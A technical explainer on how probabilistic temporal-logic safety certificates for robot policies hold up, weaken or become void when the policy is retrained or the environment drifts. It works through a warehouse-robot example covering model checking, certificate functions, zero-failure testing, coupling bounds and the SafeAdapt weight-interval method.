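# Re-certifying temporal-logic guarantees when policies or environments change

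## What a temporal-logic certificate promises and what it assumes

A temporal-logic certificate is a proof, or a statistical statement, that a given policy in a given environment satisfies a property with at least a stated probability. A policy is the rule by which a machine picks its actions. In robotics it is often a neural network trained by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. The property concerns a whole stretch of behaviour, such as "the robot never collides during a mission". Engineers write such properties in temporal logic, a family of formal languages.

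Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) note in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that reinforcement-learning methods for temporal-logic tasks may come with guarantees about the optimal policy, but typically offer none about the policy that training produced, except possibly when states and actions are finite. That policy must be certified separately, and the certificate covers one policy in one environment. Both change in use, as engineers retrain the network, floors get wet and wheels wear down. How much of the guarantee remains depends on its assumptions, which differ between kinds of certificate.

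### Policies, runs and properties

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability for each possible next state. These probabilities are called the dynamics. The model also needs a starting state, or a distribution over starting states, and a labelling function, which lists the facts that hold in each state ("the robot is touching a shelf", "the robot is at the goal"). A policy picks one of the available actions in every state. Fixing the policy reduces the decision process to a Markov chain, which moves from state to state by chance alone. A run is one path through that chain, and the satisfaction probability is the probability that a run satisfies the property. This probability depends on both the policy and the environment, so a change in either can change it.

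Temporal logic builds properties out of the labels with a few operators. "Always" requires a statement to hold at every step of the run, and "eventually" requires it to hold at some step. "Until" requires one statement to hold at every step before a second becomes true, and the second must become true at some step. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) combine the operators into an instruction for a mobile robot: survey the kitchen repeatedly, go to the meeting room right after each visit, recharge periodically, and never leave wifi range. Linear temporal logic applies the operators to discrete sequences of states. Signal temporal logic applies them to continuous signals, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and adds explicit time intervals to the operators.

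A requirement adds a threshold, the lowest acceptable satisfaction probability. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must, with probability at least 0.99, avoid collisions until it reaches its goal.

The horizon is the number of steps over which the property is judged, and it may be infinite. "No collision in the next 20 crossings" has a bounded horizon, so 20 crossings are enough to decide whether it held. "Never collide" has an unbounded horizon, so a single collision refutes it but no finite run can confirm it. A machine with a constant chance of failure at each step, however small, will eventually fail with probability one, so only a bounded version of the property makes sense for it.

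### The warehouse robot

A robot carrying goods through a warehouse crosses a shared aisle 20 times per mission. At each crossing, its wheels slip with probability 0.10. A slip ends in a collision with probability 0.02, and collisions happen only after slips, so the chance of a collision at one crossing is 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002. If the crossings are independent, the property "no collision in 20 crossings" holds with probability $0.998^{20}$, about 0.961, which meets the warehouse operator's requirement of at least 0.95.

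The margin is the difference between the certified satisfaction probability and the threshold, here about 0.011. The slip probability depends mainly on the floor and the wheels, while the chance of a collision after a slip depends mainly on how the policy recovers.

### Three ways to certify it

Probabilistic model checking computes the satisfaction probability from a complete model. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe how this works in Storm, an open-source model checker. The program builds the states and transitions from a compact description, sets up a system of equations over them, solves it, and compares the result with the threshold. For the warehouse robot the equations fit on one line. Let $V(k)$ be the probability of finishing without a collision when $k$ crossings remain. Then $V(0) = 1$ and

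$$V(k) = 0.90\,V(k-1) + 0.10 \times 0.98\,V(k-1) = 0.998\,V(k-1),$$

which gives $V(20) = 0.998^{20}$. For a neural policy, Gross uses a tool called COOL-MC, which starts from the initial state, queries the network for its action in every state it can reach, and hands the resulting chain to Storm.

The answer is exact up to a small numerical error. Model size limits this method, since the largest model in Gross's experiments had 16,496 states and a robot with a continuous position has infinitely many. The method also assumes that every transition probability in the model is correct. If the wheels slip 15% of the time on the real floor, Storm still returns 0.961, which is correct for the slip rate in the model but not for the real one.

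Continuous state spaces need another kind of proof. A supermartingale certificate is a function that assigns each state a number whose expected value falls or stays the same along runs. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* that the function is useful because it reduces a claim about whole runs to a condition on single steps. That condition can cover infinitely many states and an infinite horizon.

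For the warehouse robot, one such function equals 0.002 times the number of crossings left, or 1 after a collision. It starts at 0.04. After the first crossing, it is 0.038 with probability 0.998 and 1 with probability 0.002, which averages to just under 0.04. Because the average never rises, the probability that the function ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. The function therefore certifies a satisfaction probability of at least 0.96.

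This is slightly less than the true 0.961, and some loss of this sort is normal. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) also derives conservative lower bounds, over bounded and unbounded horizons, for tasks in which a system must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states.

A loose function can use up a thin margin entirely. A failed search for a function does not prove anything against the policy, since the rules that Abate and colleagues set out are sufficient but not necessary. With both model checking and certificate functions, each expectation in the proof uses the dynamics of a model fixed at design time.

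When no model exists, or the policy is a program whose internals can't be inspected, engineers can still use statistical model checking, which only requires that the system can be run. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes how to sample runs, check each one against the property, and infer from the results whether the probability of satisfying the property meets the threshold. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to policies that a vendor delivers as a remote service, where the buyer sees only inputs and outputs.

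*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a confidence interval that is valid however the policies were learned, provided the policies stay fixed and the validation runs are fresh.

The counting also requires independent episodes drawn from one fixed distribution, so GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a newly sampled starting state before each episode and draw all noise afresh. Independence is harder to achieve with physical robots, and *Physical AI* (2026) warns that trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. For example, twenty missions on one dry morning are weaker evidence than twenty spread over a month. Each run must also end before it can be scored, so the counting suits bounded horizons but is hard to apply to unbounded ones.

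### Confidence is a separate number

A statistical certificate includes two probabilities. The satisfaction probability is the share of the robot's warehouse missions that end without a collision, about 96 in 100. The confidence level is a property of the testing procedure: at 95% confidence, at least 95 in 100 repetitions of the whole test would yield a true bound on the satisfaction probability. Running more episodes can raise the confidence or tighten the bound, but it does not make the robot safer.

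The simplest case is a test without failures. If the satisfaction probability were 0.95 or lower, $n$ successes in a row would occur with probability at most $0.95^n$. At $n = 59$ this is 0.0485, just under 0.05. So 59 successes in 59 episodes certify 95% at 95% confidence. For a confidence $c$ and a satisfaction probability $r$ the rule is

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln r}.$$

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) obtain 58.4 from the same formula in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, assuming that trials are independent and equally likely to fail. For a target of 0.999, the number rises to 2,995, according to the documentation of the Python library `reliability`. By the calculation in *Physical AI*, 20 trials without failure are still compatible with a failure probability of up to 13.9%, and 50 with up to 5.8%, so 50 flawless missions would not be enough for the warehouse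 operator.

The rule also often rejects robots that meet the requirement by a thin margin. The warehouse robot meets its requirement, but its chance of completing 59 missions in a row without a collision is only $0.961^{59}$, or about 9%. A larger test that tolerates some failures would reject it less often. A normal approximation suggests that such a test needs roughly 2,400 missions for an 80% chance of certifying a satisfaction probability of at least 0.95 when the true value is 0.961. A team that repeats the test after every update must also divide its allowance for error among the repetitions. If the true probability exactly equaled the threshold, no finite number of episodes could distinguish the two.

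The statistical method also affects whether a certificate's stated confidence can be trusted. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the default settings of existing tools. Five of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs used a method that delivers its stated confidence, but only two of the ten that let the required precision determine the number of runs did. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution does not reliably deliver its stated confidence, and after 59 successes in 59 episodes it shrinks to the single point 100%. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution and which GS and colleagues also use.

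### What can change

The policy is the most obvious thing that can change, and its average quality is a poor guide to how a change will affect the guarantee. In one of Gross's experiments, a language model edited the weights of a network that drove a simulated taxi to make it match the optimal action in more states. Agreement rose from 37.9% to 98.4% of states, but the probability of meeting the taxi's fuel-reserve requirement fell from 1 to 0. One further edit, made using the model checker's result as feedback, restored that probability to 1.

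The dynamics can change without an engineer's involvement. A new floor polish or a worn tyre alters the slip probability of 0.10 while the policy stays the same. Drift is any change in the dynamics after certification, sudden or gradual.

The distribution of starting states affects some certificates more than others. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) uses certificate functions whose bound holds from every state in a given starting region, regardless of how often missions start from each one. A statistical certificate averages over the starting states that testers sampled. If most test missions began at a dry dock and most real ones begin at a wet dock, the success count reflects a different mix of starting states from the one in real missions.

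Sensor changes are easy to overlook because the formula stays the same. "Collision" is true when the labelling function marks it as true, and on a real robot that label may depend on a bumper switch. If the switch stops registering light contacts, fewer collisions are recorded even though the fault prevents none. If the policy uses the same faulty sensor, its behaviour changes as well.

Finally, the operator may change the property. Extending the mission from 20 crossings to 26 lowers the satisfaction probability to 0.949, below the threshold, even though the robot and floor are the same. Gross found that six networks all completed two transport jobs with probability 1, but when given a third job, four succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0. Checking the two-job property could not have revealed this difference because the faulty decisions came after the first two jobs were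 complete.

### Void is not the same as violated

A certificate is void when its assumptions no longer hold, even if the robot still meets its requirement. The requirement is violated only when the satisfaction probability is below the threshold. Suppose the certificate was calculated with a slip probability of 0.10, which then rises to 0.12. The certificate is void, but the satisfaction probability is about 0.953 and the robot still meets its requirement. At a slip probability of 0.15, the satisfaction probability is about 0.942 and the requirement is violated. At 0.08, the robot is safer than before, but the certificate is still void because the slip probability is no longer 0.10.

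Proofs by certificate function show the same gap. Lutz and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that drives from one room to the next with a certified probability of at least 0.88. An obstacle then appears in another room, making that whole room unsafe. This invalidates the certificate, even though the obstacle does not interfere with the robot's task. Giacobbe and colleagues describe a robot that approaches a target in small steps and sometimes slips back. The certificate function is the robot's distance to the target. On flat ground the robot slips with probability 0.25, and the distance falls by an average of 0.005 per step, the rate the proof requires. If a slope raises the slip probability to 0.35 at its steepest point, the distance there falls by only 0.003 per step on average, and the proof's condition fails. The robot is slower, but it still reaches the target with probability one.

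A single collision does not show whether the requirement is still satisfied or whether the assumptions still hold. Even with a valid certificate, the warehouse robot collides in about 4% of its missions. Those runs violate the property, but the requirement remains satisfied because it concerns the probability of such runs. A record without collisions does not show that the assumptions still hold, either. Slips occur about twice per mission, far more often than collisions, so a change in the floor will usually be detectable from slips long before it is detectable from collisions.

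## Judging whether a change voids the certificate

A count of slips can show that the floor has changed, but not how much the change has lowered the satisfaction probability. If an engineer can prove that the decrease is smaller than the margin, the robot still meets its requirement and nobody has to repeat the full verification.

### A bound from two robots with the same luck

Any such proof needs a measure of how far a system has moved. The usual one is total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to shift to turn one distribution into another. When the slip probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the distribution of outcomes at a crossing moves by 0.02. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, use a simulated frozen lake as an example. At first a walker always moves in the direction it chose. Then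 the ice gets slicker, and the walker moves that way only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other. Two thirds of the probability has shifted, so the distance is 2/3. (Their own formula adds up the absolute changes without halving the sum, as many papers do, and gives 4/3.)

Let $e$ be the largest distance, over all states, between the certified and the changed next-state distributions under the policy. To see how $e$ affects whole missions, imagine one robot on the old floor and one on the new floor, with their random outcomes matched wherever possible. At each crossing, both robots use the same random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Both slip if it is below 0.10, only the robot on the new floor slips if it is between 0.10 and 0.12, and neither slips if it is above 0.12. If both slip, a second shared number determines whether they collide. The robots behave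 identically until only one of them slips, which happens with probability 0.02 at each crossing.

Probabilists call this construction a coupling, and it works for any two distributions: the copies can share their next state with probability at least $1-e$. After $H$ steps they are still together with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. A property can hold in one run and fail in the other only if the two have parted, so for any property $\varphi$ that $H$ steps are enough to decide,

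$$|P_{\text{new}}(\varphi) - P_{\text{old}}(\varphi)| \;\leq\; 1-(1-e)^H \;\leq\; H e.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, get the same factor $(1-e)$ by tracking how much the two distributions overlap after each step. The simulation lemma is the standard result on how errors in a model affect the computed value of a policy. Its usual proof adds up the errors from each step, and Lobel and Parr point out that the total probability this gives can exceed 1. With $e = 0.01$ and 200 steps, $He$ equals 2, which is useless as a bound on a probability, while the compounded form gives 0.87. The two forms hardly differ for short missions and small changes.

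Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, apply the compounded bound to every property in bounded linear temporal logic and show that no smaller bound holds in general. In their worst case, one system never reaches a certain label and the other reaches it with probability $e$ at every step, so any divergence between the two runs changes whether the label is reached. The error is smaller in ordinary systems. For example, when Bian and Abate used a simplified weather model to compute the chance of two rainy days in a row within three days, the guaranteed error was at most 0.003 and the actual error was about 0.0004.

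For the warehouse robot, a margin of 0.0108 over 20 crossings allows an $e$ of about 0.00054. The bound also works when the certificate gives only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, because the true probability before the change is at least that high. A certificate function that proves 0.96 leaves a margin of 0.01 and allows an $e$ of 0.0005. A statistical certificate may leave no margin. For example, 59 successes in 59 missions certify exactly the required 0.95, so the certificate covers no change. A tester who expects changes should therefore aim to certify a probability above the requirement. At the same confidence, 74 missions without a failure would certify 0.96.

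### Weighting each change by its effect

An $e$ of 0.00054 lets the slip probability rise from 0.10 to just 0.1005. The robot actually meets its requirement as long as the chance of a collision at one crossing is at most $1 - 0.95^{1/20}$, or about 0.00256, which corresponds to a slip probability of about 0.128. The slip probability can therefore rise by 0.028, roughly 50 times what the uniform bound permits.

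Nearly all of that factor comes from the 0.02 chance that a slip ends in a collision. In the coupling, the two robots diverge as soon as one slips and the other doesn't, and the bound then uses the worst case for the rest of the mission. But a robot that slips recovers 98 times in 100, and its prospects are then as good as if it had never slipped, so only one extra slip in 50 makes a mission fail.

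A sharper bound has to take account of what happens after the parting. Let $V_k(s)$ be the probability, in the certified system, of satisfying the rest of the property from state $s$ with $k$ steps left. (The state must include a record of how far the property has got. For "no collision" this is a single bit.) Now consider a run that follows the changed system for its first $t$ steps and the certified system after that. With $t = 0$ its satisfaction probability is the certified one, and with $t = H$ it is the new one. Raising $t$ by one replaces a single transition, so the total difference is a sum of $H$ single replacements:

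$$P_{\text{new}}(\varphi) - P_{\text{old}}(\varphi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{s'} \big(p_{\text{new}}(s'\mid S_t) - p_{\text{old}}(s'\mid S_t)\big)\,V_{H-t-1}(s')\Big].$$

Here $p(s' \mid S_t)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ from $S_t$, the state after $t$ steps, and the expectation is over the states that the changed system visits. The equation is exact. If probability shifts between two next states with the same $V$, the terms cancel. A shift in a state that the robot rarely visits contributes little. Replacing every difference in $V$ by 1, the largest it could be, gives the uniform bound $He$.

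Suppose the warehouse robot's slip probability rises by $d$. "Slipped and recovered" has the same $V$ as "did not slip", so only the increase in collision probability matters, which is $0.02d$ per crossing. Over 20 crossings, the loss is at most $20 \times 0.02 \times d = 0.4d$. A margin of 0.0108 therefore allows $d$ up to about 0.027, close to the true limit of 0.028.

*Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) proves the corresponding equation for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. It also combines visits from one system with values from the other. This helps with re-certification because a model checker has already computed the old values. The engineer still needs to know where the changed robot goes, or must assume the worst state at every step, as in the $0.4d$ above. A buyer who can only run the policy and count successes doesn't have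 these values and can use only the uniform bound.

The uniform bound also depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. If the model records only whether the robot has collided, a slip with a recovery leads to the same state as a crossing without a slip. The distance then shrinks to $0.02d$, and the uniform bound alone allows a slip probability of about 0.127. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make a similar point about simulators in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. If a television is playing static in the background, a simulator that leaves out the static is a poor copy of the room but gives the right value for every policy. Conversely, they write that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

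### One margin for the policy and the environment

Both bounds concern the Markov chain that the policy and the environment form together, so they apply in the same way whichever of the two changes. If a new policy shifts at most $e_\pi$ of its action probability in any state, and new dynamics shift at most $e_D$ of the next-state probability for any state and action, then the chain moves by at most $e_\pi + e_D$, and both changes count against the same margin.

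In a company, this is easy to miss because different people look after the software and the building. Suppose a policy update makes the robot brake later and raises its slip probability from 0.10 to 0.115. The software team computes a satisfaction probability of about 0.955 and approves the update. In the same week, the building's managers choose a new floor polish, which by itself would also raise the slip probability to 0.115. They also compute 0.955 and approve the polish. Each change uses slightly more than half of the margin. Together they raise the slip probability to 0.13 and lower the satisfaction probability to about 0.949, which violates the requirement even though both checks were correct.

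Two changes together can also lower the satisfaction probability by more than the sum of their separate losses. Suppose an update worsens the robot's recovery, raising the probability that a slip ends in a collision from 0.02 to 0.024, and floor wear raises the slip probability to 0.12. Either change alone lowers the satisfaction probability by about 0.0077, to 0.953. Together they lower it by about 0.0168, rather than 0.0154, because the slip and collision probabilities multiply. The engineer can safely add the allowances for $e_\pi$ and $e_D$, which already assume the worst case in every state, but has to compute losses from the sharper equation for the combined system.

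Retraining makes this worse in a way that is hard to see in small examples. Dann and colleagues describe how a policy trained in a simulator learns to exploit the simulator's errors. A model error about one corner of the warehouse does no harm while the robot never goes there. If an update sends the robot through that corner, the same error causes a loss, even though the dynamics haven't changed since certification. So $e_D$ has to cover the actions that the new policy takes, including those the old one never took.

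Engineers should therefore also measure every change from the certified system, not from the last version they approved. An update that raises the slip probability by 0.003 uses only about a ninth of the margin, but ten such updates exceed the margin and bring the probability to 0.13.

### Why unbounded properties are fragile

As the horizon grows, $1-(1-e)^H$ approaches 1 for any positive $e$, so neither form of the uniform bound gives any assurance about a property with an unbounded horizon. A better proof would not remove this limit, because even a tiny change can lower the probability of such a property from 1 to 0. Suppose a guard rail makes collisions impossible in an aisle, so "never collide" holds with probability 1. If damage to the rail gives each crossing a one-in-a-million chance of collision, the property holds with probability 0 over unlimited crossings. Over 20 crossings, it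 still holds with probability 0.99998, and a collision becomes more likely than not only after almost 700,000 crossings.

In *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011), this kind of jump marks the boundary of a more hopeful result. If the set of possible transitions stays the same and only their probabilities change, then the satisfaction probability of any linear temporal logic property changes continuously, even over an infinite horizon. For a chain with $|S|$ states, the difference is at most

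$$(1+r)^{2|S|} - 1,$$

where $r$ is the largest relative change in any transition probability. The bound is severe in practice. To keep the loss within the warehouse robot's margin, a model with ten states could tolerate relative changes of about 0.05%, and one with 16,496 states, the largest that Gross checked, about three parts in ten million. Chatterjee argues that it is often realistic to assume a fixed set of transitions, since engineers tend to know which variables can change in a given state even when they don't know the probabilities. That seems fair for a worn tyre. It is less convincing for a broken guard rail or a forklift on a new route, where the change consists of something becoming possible.

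The same fragility can enter when engineers merge states that behave identically, a common way to shrink a model before checking it. In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) study a standard measure, from 0 to 1, of how differently two states behave. In their example, one state is at distance 0.05 from each of two others. After an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities, one of these distances grows in proportion to the change and the other jumps to 1. The jump shows up in a property that is again unbounded, whether the system eventually reaches a certain label. Fatmi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that identifies which distances can jump and needs little computation beyond that for the distances themselves. A team can run it at certification time to learn which merged states a small drift could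 separate.

One well-known theorem sounds as though it settled the matter for unbounded properties altogether. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a predictable number of samples, in every unknown environment, only if a bounded number of steps decides the property. Their proof uses two environments that look the same at first. In one, the first of two actions leads to the goal with probability $p$ and the second leads to a trap with probability $p$; in the other, the actions swap roles. Otherwise nothing happens. Until the learner has seen the goal or the trap, it can only guess, and to keep its chance of failure below $\delta$ it needs at least

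$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta = 0.1$ this is about 1,600 samples if $p$ is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know $p$, no number is large enough for every environment.

This theorem is about finding a nearly optimal policy when the transition probabilities are unknown. Re-certification usually requires only checking whether one given policy meets a threshold. When the probabilities are known, a model checker can compute the probability that the policy satisfies an unbounded property, and a certificate function can prove a bound on that probability. The theorem does not affect either method.

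The reasoning behind it does carry over to a team that no longer trusts its model and only watches the robot. However many crossings the team sees without a collision, the probability of a collision could still be above zero. Observation alone therefore cannot restore an unbounded guarantee after an unknown change.

Yang and colleagues also list ways around this problem, including using a bounded property or knowing a lower limit on every nonzero transition probability. If no possible transition had a probability below 0.001, then 2,995 tries in a given state without a collision would rule out a collision there at 95% confidence. A later paper, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023), identifies a broader class of learnable objectives: those for which, at any chosen precision, some finite number of steps determines a run's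 score. Discounted rewards qualify, but "never collide" does not, because no finite run can confirm it.

 

### Small changes in weights, large changes in actions

The size of a policy change means how much the policy's actions change, and changes in a neural network's weights are a poor measure of this. Many networks give each available action a score, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. If two actions are nearly tied for the highest score in some state, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order and move all of the probability in that state from one action to the other. Doubling every score is a large change to the network's output but doesn't change any action. The network also uses the same weights in every state, so training on one situation shifts the scores in others.

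Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a training update changes the preferred action in networks that learn Atari games. A single update, based on as few as 32 recorded transitions, changed it in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000. In the game Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states late in training, after scores had stopped improving. Near-ties between the scores of the best and second-best actions seem to be part of the cause, since a training method that widens this gap reduced the effect substantially.

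Steady scores in Pong suggest that many of these reversals do little harm to average performance. But steady scores are weak evidence about safety. In Gross's taxi example, the network came to agree with the optimal action in more states but lost its fuel guarantee. If a policy always takes its top-scoring action, changing that action in a single state makes $e_\pi$ equal to 1, and the uniform bound is then useless unless the two actions have similar consequences. The engineer has to compare next-state distributions in the states where the actions differ, and weight them by $V$. Certifying a region of network weights in advance avoids this comparison for updates that stay inside the region.

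### Sorting a change into four cases

An engineer can sort a change by answering three questions in order, always comparing the present system with the certified one.

1. Do all the certificate's assumptions still hold? If so, the certificate is still valid.
2. If they don't, or if nobody can tell, is there a trustworthy limit on the size of the change? Without one, the case is unknown.
3. Does the largest possible loss fit within the margin? If it does, the certificate is valid with a lower bound, equal to the old satisfaction probability minus the loss. If it doesn't, the certificate is void.

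Strictly speaking, the original certificate is void in the lower-bound case too, because its assumptions no longer hold. A weaker certificate, derived from the original by arithmetic, remains valid.

Whether a change voids the certificate depends on how much the certificate assumed. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes models that replace each transition probability with an interval and compute the satisfaction probability for the worst values in those intervals. If the warehouse robot's certificate had assumed a slip probability anywhere between 0.08 and 0.12, it would have certified a satisfaction probability of only 0.953, but it would remain valid if the slip probability rose to 0.12. The certificate also remains valid for a retrained network that takes the same action as the old one in every state the robot can reach.

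For the third question, it makes sense to try $He$ first, because it needs only one number, and to use the sharper equation if $He$ exceeds the margin. A shift in the distribution of starting states adds its total variation distance once, without the factor $H$, since each mission starts only once. If the limit on the change comes from measurements, its chance of error adds to the certificate's own, so two statements at 95% confidence hold together with at least 90% confidence.

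| Change to the warehouse robot | Case | Certified satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network takes the same action in every reachable state | Still valid | 0.961 |
| Mission shortened from 20 crossings to 15 | Still valid | At least 0.961 |
| Slip probability has risen, but to no more than 0.12 | Valid with a lower bound | 0.953 |
| New floor polish, no slips counted since | Unknown | None until someone measures |
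| New network, actions not yet compared | Unknown | None until someone compares them |
| Slip probability has risen to 0.13 | Void | None; the true value is 0.949 |
| Property is "never collide", and a collision has become possible | Void | None |

An unknown case needs more information, such as slip counts from a few hundred crossings, and may turn out to be any of the other three. In a void case, the size of the change is already known, and the engineer has to verify the new system, repair the part of the proof that a local change has broken, or undo the change. A lower-bound case needs no new proof but leaves less margin for the next change. If the floor is still wearing, the remaining margin lasts only for a limited validity period.

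## Restricting policy updates so that the guarantee survives

A robot that keeps learning may update its policy thousands of times a day, too often to compare its old and new actions each time. The alternative is to work out in advance which updates are harmless and block the rest. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for neural policies. It starts from a policy that is safe on one task and computes a range for each network weight. Any network whose weights stay within these ranges is provably safe on that task. The network then learns a second task within the ranges, and its updates need no further checks.

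### Labelling unsafe actions

SafeAdapt needs a function that takes a state and an action and returns 1 if the action has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step, and 0 otherwise. An engineer can often write this function without knowing the transition probabilities. On a frozen lake with holes, for example, the function returns 1 for a step towards an adjacent hole.

The program then collects the safety-critical states, those in which at least one action is unsafe, and lists the safe actions in each. A policy counts as safe if, in every safety-critical state, its highest-scoring action is on that state's list. In other states, it may take any action.

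A changed policy can take the robot to new states, which a test on the old ones would miss. Ordinary classifiers don't have this problem. A condition on all safety-critical states holds wherever the robot goes, but it requires that there be only finitely many of them.

### A box of safe weights

Whether the top action is safe is a yes-or-no matter, and a gradient-based search needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability that the policy gives to the safe actions. If a state has $m$ safe actions, the top action is certainly safe when

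$$\sum_{a\ \text{safe}} \pi(a \mid s) > \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

The safe actions then have an average probability above $1/(m+1)$, so at least one of them exceeds that value, while the unsafe actions' combined probability is below it. The condition is stricter than it needs to be. A policy that gives its one safe action a probability of 0.25 and four unsafe actions 0.1875 each would pick the safe one, but it fails the condition, which requires the safe action to have a probability above 0.5.

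The program next searches for the largest box of weights in which the condition holds. Weight $i$ may move by up to $\alpha_i$ in either direction from its original value, and the search maximises $\sum_i \log \alpha_i$, which grows with the volume of the box. The lowest safe probability anywhere in the box must stay above the threshold for the state with the most safe actions.

The box contains infinitely many networks, so the program checks them all at once with interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with a range. If an input of 2 is multiplied by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The ranges pass through each layer in turn until every action has a lowest and a highest possible score. If some safe action's lowest score is above the highest score of every unsafe action, no network in the box can choose an unsafe action in that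 state. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, who developed the box search that SafeAdapt uses, report in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) that the calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) also confined weights to intervals, but it started with wide ones and shrank them until the network was accurate enough. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that these intervals tended to collapse, leaving little room to learn.

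Interval bounds are always valid but often too wide. Suppose a value between 1.8 and 2.2 reaches a later neuron by two routes, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The two contributions cancel exactly, but interval arithmetic treats them as unrelated and returns a range from −0.4 to 0.4. This slack builds up from layer to layer, so the box has to be smaller.

Training on the second task then proceeds as usual, except that after each gradient step, the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end. For example, if a weight started at 0.50 with a half-width of 0.03 and a step takes it to 0.57, the program sets it to 0.53. This works with any gradient-based learning method.

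### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy for networks that forget old tasks. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the training objective,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $F_i$ estimates how much the old policy's output depends on weight $i$. Important weights become expensive to move, but no weight has a fixed limit.

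In Frozen Lake, a walker must cross a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the holes are in different places in the second task. In Poisoned Apple, an agent gains a point for each good apple and loses one for each poisoned apple, and the apples are arranged differently in the second task. The table gives averages over ten training runs with different random seeds.

| Environment and training | Safety-critical states with a safe choice (original task) | Safe runs (original task) | Reward (original task) | Reward (new task) |
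|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before the update | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, before the update | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, elastic weight consolidation | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
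| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On the 4×4 lake, elastic weight consolidation preserved a safe choice in 94% of the safety-critical states, but four of the ten networks still led the walker into a hole. A few unsafe choices are enough if they lie on the walker's path. The penalty can't rule them out, because a large enough reward on the new task outweighs it. Anisimov and colleagues report only one penalty strength. A stronger penalty might have preserved more safe choices, but no penalty strength would prove that the updated policy is safe.

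Poisoned Apple is weaker evidence for the method, because neither alternative ate a poisoned apple on the original task. The test runs didn't reach the states where those networks would have selected bad actions. The difference would matter if the agent started somewhere else.

### What the proof covers

At every stage of training, every network in the box picks a safe action in every safety-critical state of the original task. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, at least one safe action in every safety-critical state, and an original policy that passes the threshold. It also assumes that the robot always takes its top-scoring action, because a policy that picks at random could pick an unsafe one. Under these assumptions, a walker that starts outside the holes avoids them with probability 1 over an unbounded horizon. This guarantee is possible only because the labels forbid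 every action with any chance of harm.

Under the same strict rule, the warehouse robot may only wait, because each crossing of the aisle carries a 0.002 chance of collision and so counts as unsafe. An engineer could relax the rule by labeling an action unsafe only if its chance of collision exceeds 0.0025. The argument about top-scoring actions would still hold, and 20 crossings would satisfy the property with probability at least $0.9975^{20}$, or about 0.951. But the engineer would need to know the collision probabilities, which the original labels don't require.

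The proof also doesn't cover the second task. When the holes move, the old labels no longer describe the lake, and the network learns to avoid the new holes only through the reward. In a warehouse, a new floor polish could make a braking action unsafe even though the engineer had labelled it safe, and every network in the box might still choose it. SafeAdapt therefore doesn't help when a floor is wearing out, but it suits a robot that takes on new jobs in the same aisles, or one that alternates between two buildings and must stay safe in the first.

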